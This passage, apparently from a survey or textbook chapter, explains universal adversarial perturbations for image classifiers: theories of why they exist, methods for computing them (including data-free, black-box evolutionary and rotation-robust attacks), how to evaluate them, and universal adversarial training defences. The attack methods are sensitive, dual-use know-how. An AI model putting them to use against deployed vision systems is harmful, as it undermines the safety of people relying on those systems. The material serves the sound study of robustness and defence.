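The theorem concludes that some vector v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images and has a norm of at most

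ρ = (1/κ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

The second term is the length of the sideways step. If v is perpendicular to r and has length t, the condition for changing the label becomes κ(t² + 1) ≥ 1, which holds once t reaches 1/√κ. A random vector in S is usually not quite perpendicular to r and may point away from the boundary by roughly 1/√m of its length, so the first term compensates for this. The proof shows that random vectors of length ρ in S reach the stated fooling rate on average, so at least one does.

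With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, the bound is about 5.3 times the distance to the boundary, and with κ = 0.01 it is about 31 times. Unlike the flat-boundary theorem, this one needs no assumption about the normals, and it covers a fixed vector that the attacker always adds.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it on a small convolutional network, LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the second-derivative matrices at boundary points near 100 training images and defined S as the span of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was on average positively curved along random directions in S when S had few enough dimensions. Random vectors from S fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the norm random noise needs to fool it on most images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training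 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

They also drew cross-sections of the boundaries of LeNet and CaffeNet. The boundaries were strongly curved towards the image along universal perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, which doesn't use curvature, but nearly flat along random directions. The curved directions were partly the same in different networks, which could help explain why universal perturbations transfer.

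This is good evidence that universal perturbations lie along curved directions, but weaker evidence that curvature causes the vulnerability. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier on an input depends on the input's distance to the decision boundary, not the boundary's shape, so a curved boundary need not be easier to attack than a flat one. In neural networks, the curved and vulnerable directions merely happen to coincide. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for small universal perturbations, not a necessary one, and the fooling-rate test covered only LeNet.

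There is also the technical objection that many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces and have zero or undefined curvature everywhere. Jetley and colleagues reply that these studies estimate curvature from differences between gradients at nearby points, which in effect measures the curvature of a smooth approximation of the boundary. That seems adequate for perturbations that cross many flat pieces, but the measured curvature then depends on how far apart the points are.

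### Layers that amplify small changes

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, leave the boundary aside and look at a hidden layer. Let f(x) be the layer's output for image x, and let J(x) be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. For a small perturbation v, f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v. A perturbation that makes J(x)v large on many images disturbs the layer on all of them, and the disturbance should grow into a wrong answer as it passes through later layers. The problem to solve is therefore:

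maximise Σ over x of ‖J(x)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = L

The sum runs over a small batch of images, so maximizing it is the same as stacking their Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding the vector it stretches most. When p = q = 2, the solution is the ordinary top singular vector, scaled to length L. For other values, Khrulkov and Oseledets call it a (p, q)-singular vector, and the stretching per unit of v is the singular value. They mostly used p = ∞, which limits the change to each pixel, and q = 10. The fast gradient sign method is the special case where the loss replaces the layer and the batch is a single image. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on how many pixels may change.

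The approach needs very few images. With 64 of them and an ℓ∞ norm of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the best perturbation for VGG-19 had a fooling rate of 60% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Sixteen images were enough for 56%. But the size of the singular value is a poor guide to the fooling rate:

| Network and layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% |
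| VGG-16, third block, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19, second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19, third block, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19, third block, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet-50, first convolution | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet-50, a layer in the fifth stage | 139 | 34% |

Within each network, the layer with the smallest singular value here gave the highest fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledge that a higher singular value doesn't necessarily mean more fooling, but they argue that the values roughly track vulnerability across networks. ResNet-50 does have much lower values than the VGG networks. But VGG-16 has a higher singular value than VGG-19 in all four layers they tabulate for both, even though VGG-19 is easier to fool.

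A likely reason is that the method measures how much a layer's output changes, not whether the change affects the answer. Layers near the input gave the best perturbations, many of which look like dense patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these patterns disrupt edge detection, which most image networks learn in their early layers. This would also explain why some perturbations transferred surprisingly well between networks. The VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, while those networks' own perturbations fooled them on 52% and 44%.

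### Directions that the network classifies with

None of this explains why training would produce such sensitive directions. Jetley and colleagues argue that the network uses these same directions to classify. For each class, they estimated the directions along which the boundary between that class and all the others curves most, then ran several tests.

They began by moving images along one direction at a time and recording the class scores. Along the most positively curved direction for "frog", the frog score of a CIFAR-10 network rose in much the same way for every image. Adding a faint diamond pattern made the network classify a deer as a frog. Moving along negatively curved directions took images out of the class, and moving along flat directions had almost no effect. The score was approximately the sum of one part that depends on how much of the pattern is present and another that depends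 on everything else. A direction with this property is a universal perturbation for its class. This also explains the dominant labels observed in 2016.

Next, they kept only the images' components along chosen directions. A fairly small number of the most curved directions often recovered most of the network's accuracy on both training and test images, but the same number of flat directions did not. Several kinds of adversarial perturbation also had their largest components in the subspaces most useful for classification. When Jetley and colleagues confined an attack to the less useful subspaces, it needed much larger perturbations. Because the useful directions also help the network classify new images, its sensitivity is not ordinary overfitting.

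They conclude that suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy. In one example, they shrank AlexNet's input images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Per-input perturbations made for the original network fooled it on 41.7% of images instead of 100%, but multiplying them by ten, which still left them small, raised the rate to 88.3%.

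The conclusion holds for ordinarily trained networks, the kind Jetley and colleagues tested. It doesn't rule out a network that learns to use the same image content in a more complicated way, and they say a real solution would need something like this.

### The perturbation as the dominant feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, which the network recognises regardless of the image, and that the image acts as background noise.

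Their test uses all the network's class scores before the softmax. They run the image, the perturbation and their sum through the network separately, then correlate the scores for each part with the scores for the sum. The part with the higher correlation is dominant. As a check, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In the 445 pairs where the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, the photograph with that label had the higher correlation 96% of the time.

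When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, VGG-19's class scores correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with its scores for the original image. With per-input perturbations, the scores correlated more strongly with those for the image, even though the predicted label changed. With an untargeted universal perturbation, they again correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation, but the difference was less clear.

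If images are only background noise, an attacker should be able to compute a universal perturbation from unrelated images. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from three other photograph collections instead of ImageNet. These made GoogLeNet assign 58.9% to 60.0% of ImageNet images to the target class, compared with 59.9% for perturbations computed from ImageNet itself. But plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well, so the background seems to need some of the structure of real photographs.

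These features also do not carry over to every network. A perturbation targeting the class "sea lion" on VGG-16 caused that network to classify 82.9% of images as sea lions. The rate was 13.7% on VGG-19 and only 0.01% on ResNet-152, although the perturbation still changed 36.7% of ResNet-152's labels. The transfer of untargeted universal perturbations may therefore depend more on general disruption, such as false edges, than on recognisable class features.

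*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) provides more recent support. Sun and colleagues applied a softmax to each layer's activations and computed the entropy of the resulting probabilities, which is low when a few units dominate. In a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in deep layers the perturbed images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. The other six networks they studied behaved similarly. This places the perturbation's takeover in the later layers. The result is weaker as independent evidence because they made the perturbations with the targeted method from the 2020 paper, which is designed to produce strong class features. Low entropy might also accompany any confident wrong answer, and a comparison with per-input attacks would help settle this.

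### Where the explanations agree and where they differ

The explanations based on normals and on Jacobians are closely related. A boundary normal is the unit-length gradient of the difference between two class scores, and that gradient is the difference between two rows of the last layer's Jacobian. The methods differ mainly in which layer they use and how they weight the images. Jetley and colleagues also found that singular vectors computed from per-input perturbations, without measuring curvature, recover the directions useful for classification about as well as the curved directions do. The feature explanations can also be true, since they concern what the directions represent in the network.

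Reversing the sign of the perturbation can show whether the boundaries are flat or curved. If they are flat, v and −v should mostly fool the network on different images, as in the linear example with eight inputs, but if they curve around the image, both signs should work on the same image. Jetley and colleagues found that class scores were roughly the same for both signs, which suggests that the boundaries are curved. Their suggested explanation is that networks trained on photographs learn to ignore the sign of a contrast, because a bird may be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. Networks trained on MNIST may not show this symmetry, since the contrast between digit and background always has the same sign.

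Under the dominant-feature explanation, but not the geometric ones, the network's response to the perturbation alone should predict its response to perturbed images. The evidence for this is strong for targeted perturbations but weaker for untargeted ones, so the explanation may not cover all universal perturbations equally well.

It is less clear how useful these features are for classification. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared targeted universal and per-input perturbations on ten broad ImageNet classes. The universal ones looked more meaningful to people because the small regions that worked best on their own resembled the target class, such as a bird or a cat's head. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted, while per-input perturbations fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels.

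Park and colleagues then measured how much a network can learn from each kind of perturbation. They gave every training image a random target class, added a perturbation towards that class, and relabelled the image as that class, so that only the perturbation matched the label. A new network trained on per-input perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly. One trained on universal perturbations classified 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images at once.

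This result is evidence against the simplest reading of Jetley and colleagues, that the most vulnerable directions are also the most informative. But the experiment may understate how much useful information universal perturbations contain, because a network can learn to detect a repeated pattern without learning anything that helps with ordinary photographs. If the result is right, making a network robust to universal perturbations could reduce its accuracy less than making it robust to per-input ones.

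## How universal perturbations are computed

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm builds a universal perturbation by adding up per-image changes, computing each one with the earlier ones already in place. In 2016 they also tried the more obvious method on CaffeNet, which is to compute a perturbation for each image separately and add them all up. The sum fooled the network on far fewer images than their universal perturbation did at a comparable norm.

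### The original algorithm

The attacker starts with a perturbation v of zero, a set of images, a budget and a target fooling rate, and then goes through the images one at a time:

1. Add v to the image x. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δv, in the ℓ2 norm, that changes the label of x + v.
3. Replace v with v + Δv.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back, as in projected gradient descent. For an ℓ2 budget, this means shrinking the whole of v.

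After each pass through the images, the attacker measures the fooling rate on the set and starts another pass if the rate is below the target.

The second step uses an algorithm from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. For a linear classifier with two classes, score f(x) and weights w, the shortest change that reaches the boundary has an exact formula:

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

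The toy cat-and-dog classifier had weights (0.5, −1, 2) and gave its image a score of 0.1. The formula gives r ≈ (−0.010, +0.019, −0.038), with an ℓ2 norm of 0.044, about half that of the earlier ℓ∞ perturbation, which changed all three pixels equally.

A deep network has curved boundaries and many classes, so DeepFool treats the class scores as linear near the current point. For every other class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between that class's score and the current class's score by the length of the gap's gradient. It moves to the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2%, because the steps tend to end on the boundary instead of past it.

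DeepFool finds perturbations that are on average about 13 times shorter than those from the fast gradient sign method for CaffeNet, and 25 times shorter for GoogLeNet. It is slower, though, taking 0.8 seconds for one GoogLeNet image on a graphics card of the time, so a pass over 10,000 images could take more than two hours.

Neither part of the algorithm comes with a guarantee. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and say that it may miss the shortest perturbation. The outer loop accepts any universal perturbation that fits the budget and reaches the target, even if a smaller one exists. A change that flips the predicted label of one image can also undo the effect on others.

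The algorithm can fail on the linear example with eight inputs, where a shared perturbation shifts every score by the same amount, up to 10 in either direction. It begins with the inputs that scored 2, 5, 8 and 12, and lowers the shift to −2, −5, −8 and then −12, which the projection cuts back to −10. Three inputs have now flipped. The next input originally scored −3 but now scores −13, so the algorithm adds 13, which brings the shift to +3 and undoes all three flips. The pass ends with a shift of +10, which flips the inputs that scored −3, −6 and −9, and the next pass starts by undoing those flips. If the attacker needs to flip four of the eight inputs, the loop never ends.

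In real networks with a thousand classes, a label can change in many more ways, and the algorithm evidently works on them. But an attacker who sets the target fooling rate too high still needs to limit the number of passes over the data.

### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, dropped the per-image search and maximised the average loss directly:

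maximise (1/N) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is the universal risk, measured on N images. The attacker draws a small batch of images, adds the current δ to all of them, and computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to δ. The attacker then moves δ a step in the direction that raises the loss, projects it back into the budget, and draws the next batch. This is projected gradient descent with one perturbation for all the images, and a single backward pass computes the average gradient for the whole batch.

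The rule for choosing each step strongly affects how much the perturbation lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 42.6% when steps were proportional to the raw gradient, and to 13.8% when they used only the gradient's sign. Two other common step rules were about as effective as using the sign.

The average loss also has a flaw as an objective. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single image with an enormous loss can outweigh all the others. Suppose an attacker is choosing between two perturbations on the basis of ten images:

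| Perturbation | Loss on each image | Images misclassified | Average loss | Average loss, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 on one image, 0.1 on the other nine | 1 | 6.09 | 0.99 |
| B | 4 on all ten | 10 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A has the higher average loss, but it fools the network on only one image. Shafahi and colleagues replaced each image's loss L with min(L, β), where β is a fixed cap. With β = 9, B has the higher average. Once an image's loss exceeds β, its gradient is zero, so the next step of the search depends only on the other images. A loss of 9 means the network gives the true label a probability of about 0.01%, so raising it further gains little. In tests on Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, a cap of 9 produced stronger attacks than no cap.

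Other objectives avoid the problem in different ways. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared many of them under one set-up in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. In untargeted attacks, minimising the cosine similarity between the network's class scores for the clean and perturbed images gave the highest fooling rates overall. This similarity can't fall below −1, so no single image can dominate, and computing it doesn't require labels.

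To compare gradient ascent with the original algorithm, Shafahi and colleagues ran both for ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet training images, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. They measured accuracy on the validation images:

| | Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet) | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the original algorithm's perturbation | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under the gradient-ascent perturbation | 19.8% | 22.5% |
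| Time, original algorithm | 9,856 seconds | 6,076 seconds |
| Time, gradient ascent | 482 seconds | 953 seconds |

Gradient ascent was about 20 times faster on one network and 6 times faster on the other. The difference in speed seems more reliable than the difference in strength. The difference in strength is partly due to the limit of ten passes over a fairly small set of images. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) gave the original algorithm 40,000 images and got an error rate of 82.3% on new images for VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16.

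The new method made it practical to train networks against universal perturbations. Earlier work had treated this as infeasible because each update of the network seemed to require computing a new universal perturbation from scratch. Even at 953 seconds per perturbation, doing this for the 80,000 updates that Shafahi and colleagues used to train a CIFAR-10 network would take more than two years. Universal adversarial training instead keeps one perturbation throughout and improves it slightly with each batch, using a single step of gradient ascent that takes about as much computation as one update of the network. The original algorithm has no comparably fast step because it solves a separate problem for each image.

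### Attacks without training images

An attacker who lacks the network's training images can use unrelated photographs instead, as Zhang and colleagues did for targeted attacks. Weng and colleagues got similar fooling rates when they replaced ImageNet with Microsoft COCO, another photograph collection. Some methods use no photographs.

*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes a search for a pattern that makes the units in many layers respond as strongly as possible. If Aᵢ(δ) is the list of layer i's outputs when the network receives δ alone, the attacker minimises:

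−Σ over layers of log ‖Aᵢ(δ)‖₂

The idea is that a pattern strong enough to saturate the network's filters will corrupt the features of any image the attacker adds it to. The logarithm makes doubling a layer's output count equally in every layer, so the layers with the largest outputs don't dominate.

Early data-free methods were weak. Hayes and Danezis found that one of them raised VGG-19's error rate from 29% on clean images to only 41.1%. However, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the original algorithm outperformed the data-free approach only when it had about 10,000 images or more. Hayes and Danezis used 40,000, so the two findings are compatible.

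The gap has since narrowed. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) builds on the observation that different regions of a universal perturbation resemble different classes to the network. Its method adds noise to the unfinished perturbation, cuts random pieces out of it, enlarges them, and uses them in place of photographs. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the resulting perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 96.3% of ImageNet validation images and ResNet-152 on 85.7%. A strong recent attack that uses real images reached 98.4% and 94.0%.

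The perturbation made without images transferred better, though. When computed on ResNet-152, it fooled four other networks on an average of 77.7% of images, compared with 69.1% for the one made with real images. The method is not entirely data-free, because Lee and colleagues chose its settings using ImageNet training images. An attacker with no images might do somewhat worse.

### Generators, eigenvectors and evolution

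Hayes and Danezis trained a second network, a generator, to produce universal perturbations. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a pattern, which they scale to fit the budget and add to a batch of images. The target network's loss gradient then passes back through the pattern to update the generator. Against VGG-19, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, this gave an error rate of 84.6% on new images, slightly above the original algorithm's 82.3%. With an ℓ2 budget, the original algorithm was slightly better. Weng and colleagues also found no significant difference in fooling rate between generators and direct optimisation.

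Once a generator is trained, it can turn each new list of random numbers into another perturbation with almost no further computation, whereas the original algorithm has to be run again in full. Hayes and Danezis found that a generator trained to produce many patterns was no less effective than one trained to produce a single pattern.

Lei and colleagues computed universal perturbations for radio decoders in closed form, without repeated search, by taking the top eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ, where q is a loss gradient. Gradients from 50 batches of signals were enough. Opposite gradients cancel when the gradients themselves are averaged, but they reinforce each other in the average of qqᵀ. For example, if the gradients are (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), their ordinary average points along the second axis, while the top eigenvector points along the first, where the loss is most sensitive.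 The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so an attacker should try both. This method did more damage to the decoders than gradient ascent did, but it is unclear whether the same would hold for images.

Evolutionary search needs no gradients, so it suits an attacker who can only submit images and see the model's outputs. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, the 2026 paper whose GoogLeNet perturbation transferred to a transformer, describes one such search. It keeps a population of up to 50 candidate patterns and scores each by its misclassification rate on 64 images, minus a penalty if the pattern's norm exceeds a limit that shrinks over time. High-scoring candidates become parents, and a child takes each pixel at random from one of its two parents. Some children also get new random values in 0.5% of their pixels. The 64 images change every four generations, because keeping the same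 images risked overfitting and changing them every generation made the scores too noisy.

After 64 generations, GoogLeNet's accuracy had fallen from 69.8% to 40.6%. That required roughly 200,000 evaluations of the network (50 candidates × 64 images × 64 generations). Shafahi and colleagues' gradient attack lowered the same architecture to 19.8%, although under a different kind of budget.

It is also hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the search. The best pattern in the first generation, which was random, already had a misclassification rate of 51.6% with a norm of about 110. The best pattern in the last generation had a rate of 54.7% with a norm of about 40. The search seems mainly to have made the noise fainter without making it less harmful. Testing random noise with the final norm would help settle this.

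### Perturbations that survive rotation and contrast changes

All these attacks assume that the attacker's pattern reaches the network exactly as computed. But a sticker on a camera lens may sit at a slight angle, and its contrast changes with the light. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) tested how much this matters by randomly transforming the perturbation before adding it to the images. They tried 738 transformed copies per method and counted a copy as successful if it fooled Inception-v3 on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet test images.

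| Random changes to the perturbation | Original algorithm | Gradient ascent averaged over changes | Xu and Singh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Shift by up to 2 pixels each way | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5°, small contrast and brightness changes | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from applying random transformations during the search and maximising the average loss over both the transformations and the images. Xu and Singh's method also repeats the gradient steps on each batch until a large enough share of transformed copies succeeds.

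Because an attacker may not know which distortions to expect, Xu and Singh also computed a perturbation using generic changes to colour, shape and frequency content. At least 58% of its copies succeeded under every kind of distortion they tried, including JPEG compression and fog. They ran all of these tests in simulation because they did not have the equipment to print transparent stickers at high resolution. Still, the results suggest that the fragility of ordinary universal perturbations is weak protection against an attacker who plans for distortion.

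### What a fair evaluation needs

Every method in this section can miss the worst perturbation, so an attack gives only a lower bound on the universal risk. A low fooling rate may mean that the network is robust or that the search was poor. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network kept 42.6% accuracy under one step rule and about 13% under the others.

The test images have to be different from the ones used to compute the perturbation, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, doesn't apply to images that influenced the perturbation. If the attacker fixes the perturbation before drawing the test images, the inequality puts the measured fooling rate within 4.3 percentage points of the true one for 1,000 images, and within 0.6 points for 50,000, with 95% confidence. The gap between results on the two sets of images can be small. Shafahi and colleagues' perturbation for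 VGG-16 removed 72% of the network's accuracy on the images used to compute it and 68% on new ones. The gap could be much larger for a perturbation computed from only a few dozen images.

Results also vary between runs, because the search depends on its starting point and the order of the images. Lee and colleagues ran their attack five times on each network and reported the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points on the network under attack. The mean suits comparisons between attack methods, but the strongest run is more relevant for judging a defence, since a real attacker would use it. The evaluator should choose that run on one set of images and report its fooling rate on another, or the choice will inflate the result.

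If the network has a defence, the attacker must also compute a new perturbation against the defended version. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this in 2016 when they tested a simple defence on VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations, trained the network for five more passes with one of the ten added to about half of the images, and ran their algorithm again on the retrained network. The new perturbation had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the next attack reached 80.0%. If the network had only learned to ignore the perturbations it was trained on, a test that reused them would have missed most of this remaining weakness.

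## Universal adversarial training

The first attempt to train a network against universal perturbations was to fine-tune VGG-F on a stored pool of ten. This lowered the fooling rate only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the fine-tuning with new pools brought no further improvement.

For each training image, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the perturbation's direction but rescaled it to the smallest size that fooled the network. They did this because adding every perturbation at full strength had led to more overfitting.

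A linear classifier shows why a fixed pool is easy to overfit. A perturbation δ changes its score by w·δ, where w is the vector of weights, so training can make the classifier immune to ten perturbations by making w perpendicular to all ten. For a 227 × 227 colour image, this constrains w in only 10 of about 155,000 dimensions. The attacker can then switch to ε·sign(w) for the new weights, and this perturbation will usually do almost as much damage as before. A deep network can probably learn to ignore ten particular patterns in a similar way. Mummadi and colleagues also suspect overfitting, because the pool stays the same while the network changes.

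Computing a new universal perturbation before every update would avoid this, but it would take far too long. Later methods differ mainly in how they keep the perturbations up to date with a reasonable amount of computation.

### A growing pool of perturbations

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the stored pool but let it grow. They describe training as a game between a classifier, who wants a low loss, and a "conman", who picks one perturbation for the whole training set to raise it. They solve the game with fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951 in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. In each round:

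1. The conman finds the perturbation with the highest average loss over all the networks trained so far.
2. The classifier trains a new network to minimise the average loss over the original images and the images under every earlier perturbation.

After the last round, the defender uses a network drawn at random from the whole collection. Storing every network would take too much memory, so Pérolat and colleagues instead train a single network on a weighted mixture of the original and perturbed images. The conman then attacks only that network.

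The weights come from averaging the training objectives of all the earlier networks. Older perturbations appear in more of these objectives, so they get more weight. With three perturbations in the pool, the original images get about 62% of the weight, the oldest perturbation 22%, the next 12% and the newest 5%. This should keep the network robust to old attacks, but it puts little weight on the network's current weakness.

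Pérolat and colleagues tested the method with ℓ∞ budgets of 16 on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 24 on ImageNet, all on the 0 to 255 scale. They measured accuracy under a perturbation that the network had not yet trained on. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack almost matched clean accuracy. They also trained networks against adversarial patches as wide as half the image, which they believe was the first defence against such patches. These networks were much more accurate under attack than networks with ordinary training, the only alternative they compared.

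On CIFAR-10, they found that per-input adversarial training gave no protection against universal perturbations, which they blame on the large budget of 16. In contrast, one of Mummadi and colleagues' networks, trained per input with a budget of 14, still classified more than a quarter of images correctly until the universal perturbation reached a size of about 61. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

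Mummadi and colleagues also retested fictitious play and the fixed pool on CIFAR-10. At the same clean accuracy, both methods left the network less robust to universal perturbations than per-input adversarial training did. Both methods were also much slower, with one pass through the training data taking 3,840 seconds for fictitious play and 3,118 seconds for the fixed pool, compared with 189 seconds for per-input training.

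### One perturbation updated throughout training

Shafahi and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on universal perturbations, dropped the pool and kept only one perturbation. Their objective is:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The only difference from per-input adversarial training is that the maximum is outside the sum, so all N images share one δ. The inner maximum is the universal risk on the training images. Shafahi and colleagues don't solve it before each update of the network. Instead, their algorithm goes through the following steps for each batch of 128 images:

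1. Add the current δ to every image and compute d, the average gradient of the loss with respect to θ.
2. Update the running gradient: g ← μ·g − d. The momentum μ controls how much of the earlier gradients to keep.
3. Update the network: θ ← θ + τ·g, where τ is the learning rate.
4. Run the same images, with the same δ, through the updated network and compute h, the average gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
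5. Update the perturbation: δ ← δ + ε·sign(h).
6. Return any pixel of δ that is now outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearest limit.

Each batch starts with the δ from the previous batch, so it needs two backward passes, compared with eight for per-input training with seven PGD steps.

The step in line 5 is as large as the budget. If δ starts at zero and ε is 8, each pixel of δ moves to +8 or −8 after the first batch, and after that it can only be −8, 0 or +8. Two batches with a negative gradient take a pixel from +8 to −8, so the whole pattern can reverse that quickly. The perturbation therefore depends heavily on recent images, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that "mini-batch universal" would be a more accurate name for it.

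They also tried updating δ with steps proportional to the raw gradient and with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step. To compare the rules, they measured the network's accuracy just before and just after each update. A large drop means the network is training against a strong attack. The drop was largest with the sign rule and too small to see with the raw gradient, which also produced less robust networks.

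The CIFAR-10 results, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, date from 2018:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Accuracy under per-input attack (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-input, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-input, 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, Adam rule | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Universal, sign rule | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

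Per-input PGD training already makes the network robust to universal perturbations, which lower its accuracy by only about one point. This is consistent with the per-input risk being an upper bound on the universal risk. The main benefits of universal training here are that it gives a clean accuracy about six points higher and uses a quarter of the computation.

Universal training mattered more on ImageNet, where Shafahi and colleagues considered per-input training impossible at the budgets that universal attacks use. Training AlexNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 raised its accuracy under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. For ResNet-101, a much larger network, accuracy under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%. They don't report its clean accuracy after universal training, so any loss is unknown.

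### Reusing one backward pass

Shafahi and colleagues also describe a version that needs almost no more computation than ordinary training. It takes the gradients for θ and δ from the same backward pass and updates both together. Because it computes the gradient for δ before updating the network, the perturbation is slightly more out of date than in the alternating algorithm.

On CIFAR-10, this version had the same clean accuracy as the alternating algorithm (93.5%) but only 86.1% accuracy under universal attack, compared with 91.8%. Shafahi and colleagues call this a slight decrease, but the error rate under attack rose from 8.2% to 13.9%. On AlexNet, the difference was larger:

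| Training of AlexNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal, alternating updates | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, one backward pass | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The single backward pass may have influenced per-input training more than universal training. Shafahi and colleagues developed it into "free" adversarial training in 2019, and *SORA* continues this work in 2026.

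### Sharing a perturbation within a group

Mummadi and colleagues took a different route, called shared adversarial training. They split each batch into groups of s images and compute one perturbation per group. The corresponding expected loss is the group risk:

Group risk = E over groups of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/s) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

When the group size s is 1, the group risk is the per-input risk. For larger groups, it lies between the per-input and universal risks. An attacker could use the worst universal perturbation on every group, so each group's own worst perturbation does at least as much damage to that group. Averaged over groups, the group risk is therefore at least the universal risk. It is at most the per-input risk because an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image could always reuse the group's.

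The group risk also can't rise when the group size doubles. Splitting a random group of 2s images in half gives two random groups of s images, and the attacker could use the larger group's perturbation on both halves or find a more damaging one for each.

In the linear example with eight inputs, the attacker can shift all the scores in a group by the same amount, up to 10 in either direction. The eight inputs form 28 pairs. In 6 of them, such as 2 and 5 or −3 and −6, one shift flips both inputs. In 21 pairs, the attacker can flip only one input at a time. In the last pair, 12 and −11, the attacker can flip neither. The expected error for a random pair is therefore (6 × 1 + 21 × ½ + 1 × 0) / 28 = 33/56.

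| Group size in the eight-input example | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 (per-input risk) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 (universal risk) | 0.375 |

Minimising the group risk therefore lowers an upper bound on the universal risk, and the bound gets tighter as the groups get larger. The perturbations need not be good universal attacks, because the network only has to resist each one on the images that share it. A perturbation computed for a few images may fail on all others.

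Mummadi and colleagues run four or five PGD steps on the average loss of each group, then add the resulting perturbation to every image in the group. They train the network on a weighted sum of the group risk and the clean risk, and they cap the loss during the attack so that one image can't dominate its group. This takes as long as per-input PGD training. Zhang and colleagues say it takes 20 times as long as ordinary training. That seems too high for these experiments, since four or five PGD steps plus one update require only five or six backward passes per batch.

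### How well sharing works

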